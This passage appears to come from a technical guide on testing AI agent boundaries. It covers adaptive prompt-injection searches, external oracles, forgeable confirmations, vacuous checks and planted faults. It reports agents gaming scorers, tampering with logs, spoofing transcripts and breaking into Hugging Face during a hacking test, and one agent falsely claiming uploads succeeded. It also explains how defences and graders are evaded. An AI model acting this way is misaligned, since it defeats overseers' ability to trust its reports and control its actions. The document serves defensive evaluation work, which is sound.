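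Rahman and Kim gave a language model the filter's list and asked it to write notes that avoided everything on it. After each attempt, the model was told whether the filter had caught the note or the agent had not believed it. The notes succeeded 100 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 77 percent on GPT-4o and 62 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, all older models. These rates were the same as without the filter. On both GPT models, the first note worked.

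Rahman and Kim's own defence ignores the wording of the notes and checks a separate log of what the agent has done. It blocked every note that had beaten SENTINEL. But the search had tuned those notes against SENTINEL, so they tested the new defence only as a fixed list would. Rahman and Kim also attacked the new defence directly, for example by trying to forge log entries, and none of these attacks succeeded. However, they designed both the defence and the attacks, and their paper has not been peer reviewed.

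### Committing to a refuting observation

Most automated searchers keep the attacks that worked. If a stored attack fails a month later, the tester cannot tell whether the developer has fixed the weakness or the attack no longer fits the system. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, built a search system that also keeps explanations. Before writing an attack, the system must state a hypothesis about why the agent will fail, the condition that makes the failure possible, and an observation that would refute the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis might be that the agent will make a privileged change for anyone who claims to own a file, because it doesn't check where the claim came from. Observing the agent check the source would refute this hypothesis.

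The system then runs the attack and labels the hypothesis confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. It accepts a hypothesis after at least three confirmations, including one in which the attack did its harm, provided that:

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations in four conclusive tests give 4/6, or 0.67, which is enough. Three in five give 4/7, or 0.57, which isn't.

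Mao and colleagues tried the accepted explanations on new cases, using Claude Code and Codex with three different models. With one attack per case and no further search, 47.0 percent succeeded, compared with 32.8 percent for the best competing method. Some of this advantage may come from the model that ran the search, since their system used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for discovery, while the competing methods used Qwen-3.7-Max. On one of the three benchmarks, the fixed attacks published with the benchmark succeeded slightly more often than the new system's, so a tester should include published attacks among the starting points of a search.

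The explanations were useful for repairs. When Mao and colleagues patched the conditions named in them, attack success on one benchmark fell by 41 percentage points. A tester who commits to an explanation before the test also can't make one up after seeing the result.

This method tests the explanation of an attack, not the boundary claim. Suppose the tester predicts that the gate will miss a write by a build script. If the gate blocks the build command, that hypothesis is false, but another attack may still get past the gate. If the page also causes a forbidden write in some other way, the boundary claim is false too.

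### Weak searchers and unfair ones

When a search finds nothing, the searcher may have been poor, though the gate's designer will want to credit the gate. The evolutionary search that failed in 31 percent of the 29 scenarios missed breaches that people found. Automated attackers also have particular blind spots. Jain and colleagues note that an attacking model may refuse to write some kinds of attack, and Nasr and colleagues found no completely new strategy among those their search produced.

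Running the same searcher without the gate, as in the equal-effort comparison, shows whether it can cause a breach at all. But a searcher that passes this check may still be unable to find a flaw in the gate, because persuading an agent and evading a program are different skills.

The opposite complaint is that the searcher had advantages no real attacker would have. When Nasr and colleagues attacked text filters, their search received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, a score that the author of a hostile web page would rarely see. They also assumed an attacker with large computing resources, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They consider a defence insecure if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors.

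Whether this complaint succeeds depends on the claim. The boundary claim for the gate covers any page an attacker writes. A tester may need 40,000 runs to find a page that causes a breach, but an attacker could write the same page and use it in one run. The page therefore refutes the claim, however the tester found it. The exception is a page that contains something the attacker could not know or guess, such as a secret access token.

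A designer could make a weaker claim, for example that an attacker with 1,000 runs has less than a 5 percent chance of finding a breach. This is reasonable, and for some products it may be the only realistic claim. To test it, the tester must give the searcher the same knowledge, feedback and budget as the attacker, and repeat the whole search many times. Small differences in knowledge can matter. For example, the defense MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search beat MELON in 76 percent of cases when given no information about this mechanism and in 95 percent when given the details.

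### What to report about a search

A bare statement that "adaptive attacks failed" is almost useless. A report on a search should include:

- *Knowledge:* what the searcher knew about the gate, such as its source code or its list of permitted hosts.
- *Feedback:* what the searcher saw after each run, and how the search scored an attempt.
- *Budget:* the number of runs, separate searches and hours of human work, and which models took part.
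- *Stopping rule:* what would end the search, decided before it began.

Rahman and Kim stopped each search after ten successful notes, and they warn that this stopping rule inflates the success rate because the last note is always a success. If ten successes take 16 notes, the simple rate is 10/16, or 62.5 percent. Leaving out the last note gives 9/15, or 60 percent, which is an unbiased estimate if every note has the same chance of success.

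A tester who stops when progress stalls risks missing an attack that a longer search would find. In Nasr and colleagues' attack on a defence called Data Sentinel, the scores stayed low at first, then rose suddenly after the attacking model had found a few texts that partly worked. A tester who stopped before that rise would have wrongly declared the defence sound. None of the searches by Birur and colleagues used its full allowance of 256 queries, so they say that a failed search does not show that the model would have resisted a longer one.

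It also helps to plot breaches against the number of runs. A curve that is still rising at the end, as in the 15-round contests, indicates that the budget was too small. The average number of attempts per breach can mislead if it leaves out the failures. Against MELON on GPT-5 Mini, the median successful search took 110 queries, but 29 percent of cases withstood all 800.

For the gate, a useful report might read: *The searcher had the gate's source code and saw every command and verdict. We ran five separate searches of 200 runs, each to end early only at a confirmed breach. None found a breach. With the gate off, the same searcher caused a forbidden write within 20 runs in all five searches.*

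If a search finds a breach, someone else should be able to repeat it. In the control engineers' competition, participants run their tools on their own machines and must submit the exact inputs that broke each requirement. One of the organisers then checks those inputs. The gate's tester can likewise hand over the hostile page and the model version, privately if the developer has not yet fixed the flaw.

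## Judging a breach from outside the system

A search that ends at the first breach needs a way to recognise one. Software testers call whatever decides a test's outcome an oracle. A searcher with 1,000 runs may find a flaw in the oracle before finding one in the gate, and the search then ends with a false report of a breach. A different flaw may make the oracle miss a real breach.

An external oracle is a judge of breaches that reads the effect itself and that neither the boundary nor the attacker can write to. In a test it should meet four conditions:

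- *It reads the effect.* The verdict depends on changed files and delivered data, not on the gate's decisions.
- *It is out of reach.* Neither the gate nor the attacker can alter the evidence or the program that judges it.
- *Its criterion is fixed beforehand.* The tester writes down what counts as a breach before the first run.
- *Missing evidence counts as unknown.* A run with a lost or incomplete record is neither a breach nor a pass.

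The need to check an action's effect is clearest when a guard approves a harmful action. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a coding agent that had to upload a status report from a sandbox without network access. A program outside the sandbox sent the upload after a guard approved it. In some runs, a planted instruction told the agent to send a secret to the same service. The secret arrived in 2 of 14 attack runs, and the guard had approved both requests because it checked only the destination. Its log would show two permitted uploads. Singh and Srinivasa found the breaches by planting a new secret in each run and searching for it in what the service received.

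*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to commercial and open-source programs that attack agents automatically. In one scenario, the attacker tries to make a shopping agent email a customer's data to a seller. The oracle checks outgoing mail for the actual data. It ignores the attacking program's report, and an agent's claim to have sent the data isn't enough. An undelivered attack or a timed-out run doesn't count as resistance.

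Treating missing evidence as unknown can change a result considerably. In another experiment by Singh and Srinivasa, errors in a guard's built-in model judge left 12 of 60 attack runs without a usable result. With that guard as the only defence, four of 12 attack runs were harmful, four were harmless and four were unknown. The true share of harmful runs is therefore between 33 and 67 percent. Counting the unknown runs as harmless would have given 33 percent.

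### The policy-gate study

Jing tested a policy gate with before-and-after disk snapshots, which were an oracle of this kind. The snapshots covered a tree of decoy files that included several ways to reach one file under different names. These were symbolic links, hard links (which give a file a second name) and bind mounts (which make a directory appear in a second place).

Jing also wrote down the correct decision for each case in advance and kept a ledger that identified the exact version of the gate. An outcome counted only if the snapshots, the expected decision and the ledger agreed. If they disagreed, Jing looked for a fault in the test program, then in the decoy tree, and only then in the gate.

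Of the 65 test programs, 57 were supposed to be stopped and eight were harmless. Without the gate, Jing saw 25 of the 57 produce a forbidden effect. With the gate, none of those effects occurred, and all eight harmless programs still ran. The other 32 programs that should have been stopped left no visible effect even without the gate, so they provide little evidence that it works. When Jing gave the same policy to AppArmor, an access-control system that comes with many versions of Linux, eight of the 25 forbidden effects still occurred, so the gate did better on these programs.

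In 3 of 117 runs (2.6 percent), the tree changed in a way that comparing the snapshots could not attribute. A snapshot from before the run cannot contain a file that the program creates during it. If the program also gives that file a second name, the comparison may fail to connect the two names. Jing treats this as a limit of the method, not a defect of the gate. Another pass over the tree after the run could trace the new links, but only after any damage was done.

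An accurate oracle can also lead to a wrong conclusion if the test starts from the wrong state. Jing's first run with the gate showed an escape that had not occurred without it, and the gate's score on a separate table of 61 cases fell to 59. Jing first reported the escape as a defect in the gate, but the previous run had damaged the disk image, and replacing the decoy files had not repaired it. The gate could no longer recognise a protected object under its second name. After Jing restored the image, the escape no longer occurred and the score returned to 61.

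One of Jing's rounds used automatically filled declarations and measured nothing new. No oracle would have exposed this fault, because the gate's verdicts were real. Jing found it only by examining how the cases were built.

The decoy tree also covers only files. A program that sent data over the network would leave the tree unchanged, so the coding agent's tester needs a network monitor as well.

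### The same separation in other tests

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let AI agents attack programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. The controllers were real and ran simulated plants. An agent had to bring a plant into a harmful state and keep it there. A server outside the agent's reach recorded the plant's condition at a fixed rate. After the run, fixed rules determined the result without counting the agent's own statements.

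In 75 of 240 runs, or 31 percent, the agent kept the plant in the harmful state for the required time. In another 62, it changed a value that the controller used to run the plant but didn't achieve the full objective. An oracle that counted those changes as successes would have reported 137 successful runs, or 57 percent.

This problem is harder in benchmarks for coding agents, because the grader usually has to run the agent's program, which may interfere with the grading. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, separate running a program from judging it. In one task, the agent must extend a small programming language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". Their framework, SplitBench, runs the agent's program in an environment that it treats as hostile. A separate program holds the expected answer and compares it with the output, so a false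 report that all tests passed does not affect the grade.

Houlamy and colleagues then had agents attack the converted tasks, with access to the grading code but not to the answers. SplitBench rejected 75 percent of their completed attempts. Most of the others exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and none used a flaw in SplitBench itself. The original graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks written during conversion, and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result on these attacks proves little, because a converted task had to reject its attacks before it could enter the study. The original graders' result is better evidence, since it shows how often attacks could get past them.

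An agent's program can attack the judging program through the evidence it supplies. In one converted task, the judging program used a number from the agent's program to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could exhaust the machine's memory. SplitBench now limits the size and format of the evidence it accepts. An attempt fails if the agent's program crashes its own environment. If the test equipment breaks, the attempt is invalid and never counts as a pass.

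In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) dealt with agents that had administrator rights inside their sandboxes and could replace almost any file, including the tools that checked for tampering. They rejected comparing a hash of each checking tool with the original's as circular, because the program that computes the hash is in the same sandbox and the agent could replace it too. Uploading a fresh checker doesn't help either, because the agent controls the shell that runs it and can put clean files back during the check.

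Zarov and colleagues use a server outside the sandbox to fetch a list of important files, with the time each one last changed, and compare it with a list from the start of the run. This check is only partly external, because tools inside the sandbox still produce the list. An agent that replaced several of these tools in a coordinated way could hide its changes. Zarov and colleagues had not seen this happen, and the log of tool calls they keep outside the sandbox would show it. For the coding agent, the tester can avoid relying on these tools by stopping the virtual machine and reading its disk from the host.

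Zarov and colleagues also rejected a rule that would abort grading whenever a protective layer failed, because an agent could then disable the layer to avoid a grade. Unknown verdicts have the same weakness, because a hostile page that can crash the recorder can turn a breach into an unknown. The tester should therefore report every unknown run and find out what caused it.

Container-escape benchmarks, such as the one in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), test for a breach using a secret text outside the container. An agent should be able to report the text only after getting out.

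### Altered transcripts in the Hugging Face incident

Testers often judge a run by its transcript, the record of an agent's messages, commands and results. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed why this is risky. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later found during a total of six days at OpenAI.

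According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, within four hours the agents developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used an unsanctioned message board during the incident.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives 7 percent as the share of spoofed transcripts among those the investigators examined. If that share held for all transcripts, a reviewer who drew 20 at random would have a 77 percent chance of getting at least one spoofed transcript. But the figure is a second-hand one, and it applies to the rest only if the investigators examined a representative sample. It could also be too low, because a good forgery may go unnoticed. Nor does the percentage show how many of the spoofed transcripts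 concealed a breach.

It would also be wrong to apply the figure to other agents. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that this was a single incident in which OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safety settings. They still draw the general lesson that "a system that breached the boundary is no witness that it held", and therefore recommend recording boundary monitoring results separately from the transcript review.

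Transcripts can mislead even when nobody has altered them. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, a strict filter refused four uploads, and each time the agent claimed it had published the report, although the service had received nothing. A tester who relied on the agent's final message would have recorded four successful uploads, two of them containing a secret.

Transcripts are still useful for finding where to look. Anthropic found the incidents in its own evaluations by reviewing transcripts, which gave it outside organisations to contact and real systems to check. A suspicious transcript is a good reason to examine the disk and the network records, but they still need examining when the transcript is clean.

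### Breaches that an oracle misses

An oracle that is beyond the system's reach can still miss a breach. In a further 72 runs, Singh and Srinivasa included attacks that told the agent to encode a secret file before uploading it. Their oracle, which they had defined in advance, found five encoded disclosures. When they later decoded the uploads independently, they found three more. One was in a run without any defence. The other two were in runs protected only by the guard, and they raised the number of harmful attack runs under that defence from two of six to four of six.

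The encoding was base64, a standard way to write data as ordinary characters. It converts three bytes at a time, so the encoded form of a secret depends on its position in the file. An oracle that searches for a single encoded form can easily miss the same secret at a different position. Decoding the whole upload before searching it is safer, although an attacker may choose an encoding that the tester didn't expect.

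Singh and Srinivasa kept the original count and reported the corrected one beside it. This is a sensible way to reconcile a fixed criterion with later discoveries. Unless testers can correct an oracle, known breaches will stay out of the results. But readers also need to see the original verdicts to tell whether the testers changed the criterion to suit the outcome.

They also prove a limited result about a later version of their oracle. Whenever it reports harm, the saved records contain specific evidence, such as the secret in an upload or a changed file, because its rules allow a verdict of harm only when such evidence exists. But it can miss a file that the agent changed and then restored, or data sent through a channel that nobody recorded.

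### Breaches that never happened

A false breach is a particular danger when the oracle relies on text that an attacker can write. Security scanners often have this problem, because they attack a website and then use its reply to decide whether the attack worked. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) examined all 15 confirmation rules in one such system and forged a confirmation from nine of them.

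One rule checked for signs that a website was exposing sensitive data. Fujiyama and Shamim wrote six versions of it and tested them on 161 replies that the original rule had correctly left unconfirmed. When they added the sentence "no password is returned to the client", the two versions that searched for words reported an exposure in 88 percent of cases. The shortest successful forgeries were three characters long, such as "otp" (one-time password).

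Fujiyama and Shamim predict which rules an attacker can forge from two yes-or-no questions. Let *R* be 1 if material controlled by the attacker reaches the decision, and *K* be 1 if the attacker can know the value that decides it. Then:

G = R × K

A rule is forgeable if G = 1. This includes self-attested checks, where the subject supplies the decisive value. A secret can protect a rule from forgery. For example, one of the six unforgeable rules looks for a random marker in the website's reply. The attacker can write the reply (R = 1) but doesn't know the marker (K = 0), so G = 0.

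They tested this formula on 16 other rules, recording their predictions before any attack. The attacker forged all 12 rules they had predicted to be forgeable and none of the other four. However, they had started allowing the attacker to insert line breaks after one prediction failed. Under the original restrictions, 13 of the 16 predictions were correct. The formula also did well on 10,925 rules from public scanner templates, though these tests used the rules' specifications and not live websites.

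Fujiyama and Shamim repaired the rules by basing the decision on evidence the attacker couldn't write or, where no such evidence existed, by requiring two separate signals. Successful forgeries fell from 97 percent to zero, but the system then confirmed only 18 percent of the findings it had previously accepted. Adding a third verdict, which refers uncertain cases to a person, avoided this loss. The system still confirmed 18 percent automatically and sent the other 82 percent for review.

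This protection assumes that the scanned website is not the attacker. A hostile website receives both the random marker and the address to which a successful attack should report, so it can fake the evidence that depends on them. A website assumed to be hostile could satisfy all of the public scanner rules. An oracle is therefore external only relative to a threat model, and the tester needs to check that it is external under the threat model in the boundary claim.

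### Fixed rules and model judges

An oracle may apply a fixed rule or ask a language model to judge the evidence. Fujiyama and Shamim compared both on the same scanner findings. The figures for forgeries are averages over attackers who could write different shares of the reply:

| Judge | Accepted findings confirmed | Forged findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Original fixed rule | 100% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 29% |
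| DeepSeek Coder V2 16B | 61% | 0% |
| Majority of six models | 55% | 6% |
| Fixed rule, then the six models | 100% | 99% |

The fixed rule's perfect score in the middle column means little, because the scanner's own rules had decided which findings belonged there and the comparison therefore favours them. In the last column, which is more informative, the fixed rule usually failed once the attacker controlled 2 percent of the reply, compared with a median of 50 percent for the models. Combining the rule with the models made things worse, because the combined system accepted any finding that either part confirmed.

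These results don't show that models make better oracles in general. The fixed rule was easy to fool because it searched for words that anyone could write. A fixed rule that reads the disk would not have this weakness. The models tested were also small, with at most 16 billion parameters, so leading commercial models might do better or fail in other ways.

A model judge can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. When Fujiyama and Shamim repeated a test with the same panel of models, only 0.3 percent of verdicts changed. But when they replaced some of the models, the verdict changed in 6 of 34 cases. A report should name the models on the panel, because high consistency may only show that the same models repeat the same mistakes.

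Practical failures also matter. The 12 unusable runs in Singh and Srinivasa's experiment came from a judge that was part of the guard and failed on 12 of its 18 calls. When they replayed the calls, the same 12 reached the judge's 256-token output limit before producing a complete verdict. With a 2,048-token limit, all 18 produced one.

Fixed rules let others repeat the judgement exactly. SplitBench stores the evidence for each case, so anyone with that evidence and the expected answers can recompute the verdict. A model judge is more useful when the forbidden effect depends on meaning, for example when an agent reveals a confidential contract by paraphrasing it and a search for the original text finds nothing.

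For the coding agent, two of the forbidden effects can be identified without interpreting content. Any change to a file outside /work is a breach, and so is any transfer to an unlisted host. A tester can check for both by applying a fixed rule to the disk and the network traffic. An attacker can't fake either effect without causing it, provided that nothing else uses the test machine.

The package registry is harder to judge because the agent is allowed to upload some things to it, but not the company's source code. The tester can put a new random string in the source code before each run, then decode every upload and search for the string. A model can look for rewritten code that no longer contains the string and refer suspicious uploads to a person. Before relying on these checks, the tester should upload a file containing the string to confirm that the oracle reports it.

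## Testing whether the test can fail

The trial upload to the package registry tests only one check, and the rest of the test needs a similar trial. If the tester mistypes the path of the disk snapshots, for example, the comparison program receives two empty lists of files, finds no difference, and reports that nothing outside /work has changed. It would report the same after any breach, so the result is no evidence that the gate works.

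### Checks that pass when nothing is there

A vacuous check passes because the thing it should examine is absent. Bhardwaj and colleagues define the term for programs that check an AI agent's finished work. A checker that tests condition *P* is vacuous if P(∅) is true, where ∅ stands for missing or empty work. An agent can pass such a checker by deleting its work.

One of their own checkers had this fault. The agent had to correct a set of accounts that didn't balance, and the checker required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty set of accounts meets both conditions, since zero equals zero and no transaction lacks a category. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the checker did not enforce this.

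Reviewers tend to miss such faults because each condition is correct on its own. But a test that checks every member of a set passes when the set is empty. Bhardwaj and colleagues searched the 2,811 test functions of their own software and found 14 with this fault. To confirm it, they disabled the step that registers the system's tools. Three security tests still passed, including one for the rule that no tool accepts a file path, because there were no tools left to check. A developer had written one of the 14 on a day spent repairing faults of this kind.

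The remedy is to require that the data being tested exists, and in the right quantity where that is known. The repaired accounts checker also requires that all the original transactions are still present. For the coding agent, the comparison program should count the files in each snapshot and stop if there are too few. The test should also confirm that the network monitor recorded at least the agent's permitted traffic to the code server.

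Mathematical proofs can have the same fault. A theorem of the form "if these conditions hold, no forbidden transfer occurs" is true but useless if the conditions can never hold. *Mechanizing Typed Regulatory Actions for Security Tokens* (Kim, 2026) therefore includes concrete examples that meet the conditions of such theorems.

A check can also examine plenty of material and still be unable to fail, as in the round of Jing's study where every declaration automatically matched its command. Planting a fault would reveal this problem, unlike counting files.

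### Planting a fault

A seeded defect is a fault added on purpose to see whether a test detects it. Software engineers have used this idea since 1978 and call it mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change. They then run the test suite on every mutant and count the changes it fails to detect.

For the gate, the procedure has five steps:

1. *Plant.* The tester copies the gate and puts one known fault into the copy, for example by removing the rule on redirected output.
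2. *Confirm.* The tester exploits the fault by hand and sees a file outside /work change.
3. *Run.* The whole test runs on the faulty copy, from the hostile pages to the final report.
4. *Count misses.* If the report says that no breach occurred, the test has missed the fault.
5. *Count false alarms.* The same test runs on an unmodified copy, and the tester counts the breaches it reports there.

The tester needs to run the whole test, because any part of it can hide a breach. The hostile pages may never use redirection, the snapshot may leave out the home directory, or the program that writes the report may drop a line. If the test misses the fault, the tester can work back through these stages to find the one that failed.

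The unmodified copy is necessary because a test that always reports a breach would catch every planted fault. However, an alarm on that copy may indicate a real, unknown breach, so the tester should look at the disk before calling the alarm false.

Step 2 deals with changes that make no difference. If file permissions also prevent redirected output from reaching the home directory, removing the gate's rule may have no effect, in which case no test could detect the removal. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that if every missed fault is assumed harmless and discarded without manual confirmation, the miss rate will be zero however bad the test is.

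A planted fault may also make the test hang. When Bhardwaj and colleagues undid one of their repairs, the test meant to detect this ran forever instead of failing. They recommend a time limit for each planted fault and a separate label for runs that exceed it.

### Zero misses in 209 and 14 in 60

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to a catalogue of 69 tasks for AI agents, each with its own checker. Here they planted defects in the agents' finished work to see whether the checkers would accept it. The measurements exposed 47 faults in the checkers, which had passed review and were already in use.

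The paper classifies all 47 as vacuous, but this seems too broad. Twenty were checkers that accepted defective work, and another 14 still did so after a partial repair. The other 13 made different errors. Two rejected correct work, and 11 reported that they could not run when they should have rejected the work.

The measuring software also had a vacuous check. The software could load only one type of checker and silently skipped the others, so its first results covered 34 tasks instead of 57. A safeguard against unjustified exclusions missed this because it could read only that same type. In the corrected run, 84 of 233 altered pieces of work were marked "could not run" and excluded from the calculation. The rate of wrongly accepted work had looked perfect partly because the hard cases were excluded.

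The defects were generated in two ways to avoid tailoring them to the checkers. In the first, a program without access to the checkers damaged finished work by replacing a whole file with nothing, blank space or filler text. A separate test inspected the program's code and rejected any version that loaded a checker, read a checker's source code, treated particular tasks differently by name or started another program.

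In the second, five AI agents saw a task's stated purpose and a finished piece of work, but not the checker. They had to edit the work so that it met the letter of the requirement but defeated its intent. One edit kept the required heading of a contract clause but reversed the obligation under it. Another split a password into two pieces of text that the program rejoined. The agents' edits exposed 16 faults. Four were in the checker for a task that required every program module to have a test. The damaging program could not handle that task because it changed one file at a time, and the requirement concerned the relation between two files.

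The damaging program was not fully separate from the checkers. It started from work that the checkers had already accepted, and it could read some of their reference data. The same people also wrote the tasks, the checkers and the damaging program, and they developed the program while repairing the checkers. What they remembered about the checkers could have influenced the program, and inspecting the code cannot rule that out.

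After the repairs, the checkers accepted none of the 209 defective pieces of work, 171 from the damaging program and 38 from the agents. They accepted all 62 pieces that the program had changed harmlessly, so they weren't just rejecting everything. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate at which they accepted defective work was 1.8 percent.

The authors then left the checkers unchanged and planted a new family of defects, which kept the structure of the work but removed its content. Examples include a document with headings and no text, and a program whose functions do nothing. The results were very different:

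| | Original defects, after repair | New family, same checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Defective work accepted | 0 of 209 | 14 of 60 (23.3%) |
| 95% interval | up to 1.8% | 14.4% to 35.4% |
| Correct work rejected | 0 of 62 | 0 of 35 |

The zero showed that the original defects could reveal no more faults in the checker. Those same defects had guided the repairs and were then used to measure the result, and almost any checker would reach zero after enough rounds of this. The 1.8 percent bound applies only to further defects of the same kinds.

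Three of the 14 involved checkers for legal documents that accepted headings with no text under them, so a data-processing agreement with empty clauses passed. The same fault had already been found and repaired in the checker for an operations manual, but not in these three. The original defects could not reveal it because they erased whole files, and the checkers detected the missing headings.

The new count also needed correcting. The checkers first accepted 21 of 67 altered pieces, but in seven of those cases the alteration had not made the work wrong. For example, one task required tests without fixed delays, and emptying the tests removed the delays. The authors examined all 21 cases and excluded those seven, which left 14 of 60, or 23.3 percent. Excluding them was right, but the authors made that judgement after seeing the results, so it helps that they published their reasons. The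 23.3 percent applies only to this family of defects and does not predict how often the checkers would accept ordinary bad work.

### Faults in the judge

An external oracle needs to be tested with planted faults as much as a gate does, because a broken oracle can make every run look clean. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) tested the oracle of τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer requests by changing a database. To decide whether an agent succeeded, the oracle compares the database with the state that a reference solution would produce.

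Chen wrote eight checks. Five require that scoring change nothing. For example, scoring the same run twice must give the same verdict. The other three use runs whose correct verdict is known: an agent that achieves nothing must fail, while the reference solution and an accepted alternative spelling of a required answer must both pass.

Chen then planted 21 variants of seven classes of fault in the oracle, such as always returning a pass or ignoring the database. Chen tried each variant on two parts of the benchmark and on a small artificial benchmark. Of the 63 combinations, 57 behaved measurably differently from the correct oracle. The checks caught 54 of these and raised no alarm on the correct oracle. Chen reports the six combinations with no measurable difference as unresolved instead of assuming they were harmless.

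All three misses came from one variant, in which the oracle hides its own errors. One check was supposed to examine what happens after an error, but the fault had hidden the error that the check needed in order to run. The check therefore recorded "not applicable" and raised no alarm. A tester should investigate any check that is suddenly no longer applicable.

One of the planted faults copied a real one. The original oracle worked out the correct result by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution, then left the database in that state. This did not affect the benchmark's own software, which did not read the database again. Chen's software scored each run again after the run ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye could pass the database check.

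Chen replayed the recorded actions of 4,320 runs on a clean database. The number that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3 to 65.5 percent. The fault had also distorted the ranking of the four agents, and the one with the highest score dropped to third. Scoring one finished run twice and comparing the verdicts would have exposed the problem without requiring the correct answers.

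The checks caught 54 of 57 planted faults, but Chen wrote all of them, so the result doesn't measure how often the checks would catch unknown faults. An attempt to apply the checks to a second benchmark failed because an outside program could not reconstruct the correct final state from the benchmark's records.

### A probe on the wrong side of the fence

*SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) describes a benchmark that compares working methods for coding agents. A sandbox was supposed to keep the agents away from passwords and reference solutions. Before the runs, a probe tried to read protected files through the shell and through another program. The sandbox blocked both attempts, so it passed the check.

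But the agent also had a built-in tool for reading files, which ran in the surrounding software, outside the sandbox. The probe could not detect this hole because all its attempts came from inside the sandbox, so the certificate did not cover it. Hickey found the hole only after the main measurements. In 278 transcripts from one group of runs, no agent had used the tool to try to read a protected path. In another group, one agent had tried and the software had not stopped it, but the file didn't exist. The hole therefore seems to have done little damage in these runs.

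The tester needs to place a harmless decoy file among the protected files and have the agent request it through every tool it has, which for the coding agent means the file tool and the web tool as well as the shell. Planting a fault in the sandbox, such as switching it off, would not have helped, because the probe would have read the protected files, raised the alarm and seemed to work.

Hickey also found that one judging program's documentation said the program ran in a sandbox, but a search of the program's code found only the comment making this claim.

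Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, planted defects more widely. In this project, AI agents write programs that check mathematical proofs, and other tools make sure that the agents follow the project's rules. Philipp's team of agents put a catalogue of defects through these controls:

| Planted defect | Number | Accepted at first | Accepted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False proof | 5 | 0 | – |
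| Faulty translation between tools | 39 | 0 | – |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden way around verification | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Vacuous test | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| False verdict in the output code | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The proof checkers rejected every false proof, but the tools that enforced the rules let many defects through. None of these tools checked for tests that could not fail, so all seven such tests passed. The seven included a skipped test, an empty test, a comparison of a file with itself, and a comparison whose failure the script ignored. The project had already produced a real example, a loop that compared no files because the file names were wrong.

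The zeros in the last column come from rerunning the catalogue that had guided the repairs, so like the first result of Bhardwaj and colleagues, they show only that the known defects no longer pass. Philipp acknowledges this limitation, which the last row illustrates. After the first repair of the output code, an outside reviewer devised two more variants, and both got past the repair.

The new check for vacuous tests detects the seven known forms. It can't detect a test that runs properly but never reaches the code under attack, which is the same problem as an attack that never reaches the gate. Philipp leaves such tests to human review.

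### Settling the rules before the runs

A test that can detect a fault may still never lead to an unwelcome conclusion if the tester decides what the results mean only after seeing them. Pre-registration prevents some of this. Before the first run, the tester writes a dated document stating the claim, the number of runs, the scoring rules, the reasons for excluding a run and the planned analysis.

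*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) frankly describes what happens without such a test. In the system it studies, an AI agent looks for security flaws in a practice website, a second model reviews the agent's findings, and program code enforces the second model's verdicts. In a pilot, Moutesidis compared the full system with four versions that each lacked one part, running each version three times. The results seemed to show that the review stage made the reports more accurate.

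Moutesidis then asked a language model to attack the pilot, and concluded that its main results did not hold up:

- Moutesidis had written the scoring rubric after seeing the runs. It turned out to be a keyword filter fitted to the titles of the findings in those 15 runs, and it counted anything it didn't recognise as false.
- All three runs with the review stage had scored higher than all three without it. Six scores can fall into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of them the groups separate completely. Chance alone would therefore produce such a result in one comparison out of ten. Five versions allow ten comparisons, and exactly one showed a complete separation.
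- One prompt had told the agent that it was part of a controlled experiment.
- The pilot reported that the agent had contacted a forbidden test address in none of 15 runs. Only 14 runs had been measured, and the other had counted as zero.

Moutesidis now treats the pilot as a way to find defects, not as evidence about accuracy. A second study of 20 runs fixed the run order, scoring guide, exclusions and statistical tests in advance. The review stage removed a median of two findings per run before the report, compared with none when it was switched off. A median of 47.1 percent of reported findings were correct with the stage and 35.3 percent without it. These percentages are preliminary because a language model judged the findings and the planned human check has not been completed.

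Pre-registration also keeps failed predictions visible. *Adversarial Evidence-Plane Robustness for Bounded Agent Assurance* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a test with 14 kinds of damage to an agent's records and a target of no unsafe conclusions from the damaged records, both set in advance. The system reached unsafe conclusions in 23 of 126 evaluations, so it failed. If its designers had set the target afterwards, they could have presented the 82 percent of evaluations without unsafe conclusions as a success. A later analysis suggested that two of the 23 might be scoring errors, but the reported result remained 23.

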